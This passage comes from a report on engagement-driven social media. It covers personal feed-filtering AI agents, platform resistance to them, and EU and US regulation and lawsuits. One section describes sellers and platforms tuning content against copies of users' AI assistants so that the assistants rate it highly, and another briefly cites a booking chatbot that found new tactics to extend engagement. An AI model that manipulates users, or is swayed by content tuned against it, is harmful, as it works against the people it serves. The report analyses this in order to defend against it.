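|---|---|---|
| The platform | −1.36 | −1.72 |
| An extension, from the platform's top 70 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| An independent service, from all clips | 3.85 | 4.86 |

Even the extension helps a lot, but it chooses from the platform's top 70 clips, which become more tempting and less valuable as the platform searches more clips. The independent service benefits from the larger catalogue.

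Most large platforms don't offer outsiders the access that Bluesky does, and their terms often forbid automated tools. In 2021, Facebook banned the developer Louis Barclay and threatened him with legal action over Unfollow Everything, an extension that emptied people's feeds by unfollowing all their friends and pages. The researcher Ethan Zuckerman later asked a court to declare that he could release a similar tool, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024 because he hadn't built it yet. In a similar dispute, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users.

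Platforms have some good reasons for rules that let them block tools that read a user's feed, since those tools can also read private posts by the user's friends. But a platform can use the same rules to block a tool that reduces viewing time.

Someone also has to pay for the agent. Collecting and indexing every post on Bluesky's network costs thousands of dollars a month, according to MySky's developers. If the monthly bill were $6,000, that would be ten cents for each of MySky's daily users, though scoring posts with a language model would add to it. A subscription could cover this, but many people won't pay for something that replaces a free feed. If adverts funded the agent, its developers would have the same reason as the platform to keep people watching.

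Attie's funding raises a related problem because Bluesky, which runs the network, also makes the agent. *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (Begeek, 2026) links Attie's new research mode to Bluesky's slowing growth and search for revenue. *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by October people could also use Attie to make games, quizzes and polls to share. A company under pressure to grow may favour features like these over ones that help people leave sooner.

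### When both sides have capable AI

A platform or seller could respond to people's agents by learning to influence them. El and Zou suggest that sellers' models may one day write product descriptions mainly for buyers' AI assistants. Training against simulated customers would then become more effective, because the real customer would be a language model too. A seller could run millions of practice sales against a copy of a popular assistant and keep whatever wording worked.

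Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms are harder to fool than people, and the agent does still have some advantage. It doesn't get tired, and it can check a seller's claims against other sources before buying. What a seller learns from practicing on one assistant is also less useful if people use many different ones, or if the developer updates it often.

An agent can resist a platform more easily if it only has to enforce a clear limit. A program that closes a video app at eleven doesn't read the next video's description, so a persuasive description has no effect on it. The platform would have to persuade the viewer to change the limit, which is harder if the change takes effect the next morning. An agent that judges which clips are worth watching is easier to manipulate, because the platform can design clips that the agent will rate highly.

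### What laws and court cases change

Lawmakers, regulators and courts have tried several ways to change what platforms do.

| Measure | Whom it protects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU right to a feed without profiling | Everyone on the largest platforms | Requires a choice |
| EU's February 2026 case against TikTok | Users, especially minors and vulnerable adults | Would mainly restrict habit levers |
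| EU's November 2026 case against TikTok | Users, especially minors and vulnerable adults | Could change the objective |
| New York and California laws | Minors | Restrict notifications and change the default feed |
| Los Angeles verdict | One plaintiff directly | Makes harmful design more expensive |

Measurements of how these have affected people's viewing are hard to find, partly because TikTok hasn't yet had to change anything in response to the EU's two cases.

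Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (predictions about people based on their personal data). In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch Facebook and Instagram users back to the personalised feed after they had chosen the version without profiling.

The effect on total viewing is probably small. If 3% of Facebook users chose such a feed and spent 20% less time there, as people did in the 2020 experiment with a chronological feed, total viewing would fall by 0.6%. The option lets people refuse predictions but doesn't let them say what they want instead. A feed that followed a written request might count as profiling.

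State laws could also restrict a minor's feed steered by a standing written request in the same way as one that maximises watch time. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that stop platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed", or sending them notifications from one between midnight and six in the morning, unless a parent consents. An addictive feed is, roughly, one that selects posts using information about the user, including information the user provides. The laws make exceptions for things like following an account, but a standing written request might not qualify.

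New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state finalises its rules, which the attorney general proposed in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand. The state's requirement to check users' ages is due to begin in January 2027.

The European Commission's February case against TikTok goes further than offering people a choice. In its preliminary finding, the Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, according to Net.hr's *TikTok pod povećalom Europske komisije*. It said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found that people could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its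 recommender.

Removing a habit-forming feature does not change the system's objective, so a capable system may find another way to extend viewing, as the booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment found another tactic. A night-time break is harder to get around than a ban on one feature because it limits viewing directly.

The Commission came closer to challenging the objective on 6 November, when it objected that TikTok's feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that one described it as "addressing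 a business model". But the preliminary finding concerns how well TikTok assessed and reduced the risks. TikTok might be able to satisfy the Commission by limiting repeated videos on a few sensitive topics and ranking everything else by engagement.

Both findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest them. It called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in turnover it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

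American courts have instead made companies pay for past harm. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps compulsively as a child. Her lawyers focused on the apps' design rather than on what people posted. The jury awarded her $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70% (KIOS, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

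The sum is tiny for these companies, but hers was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to go to trial (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). If 1,500 cases each cost $6 million, the total would be $9 billion. This only shows the possible scale, because the cases differ and many may fail or settle. Legal pressure has already led to one change, the opt-out for American teenagers on Instagram.

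The threat of damages can deter a company from causing harm through any feature, so the company can't escape it just by replacing one habit-forming feature with another. But it deters only harms that someone can prove and thinks worth suing over. An adult who loses two hours' sleep a few nights a week is unlikely to prove the harm or think it worth a lawsuit.
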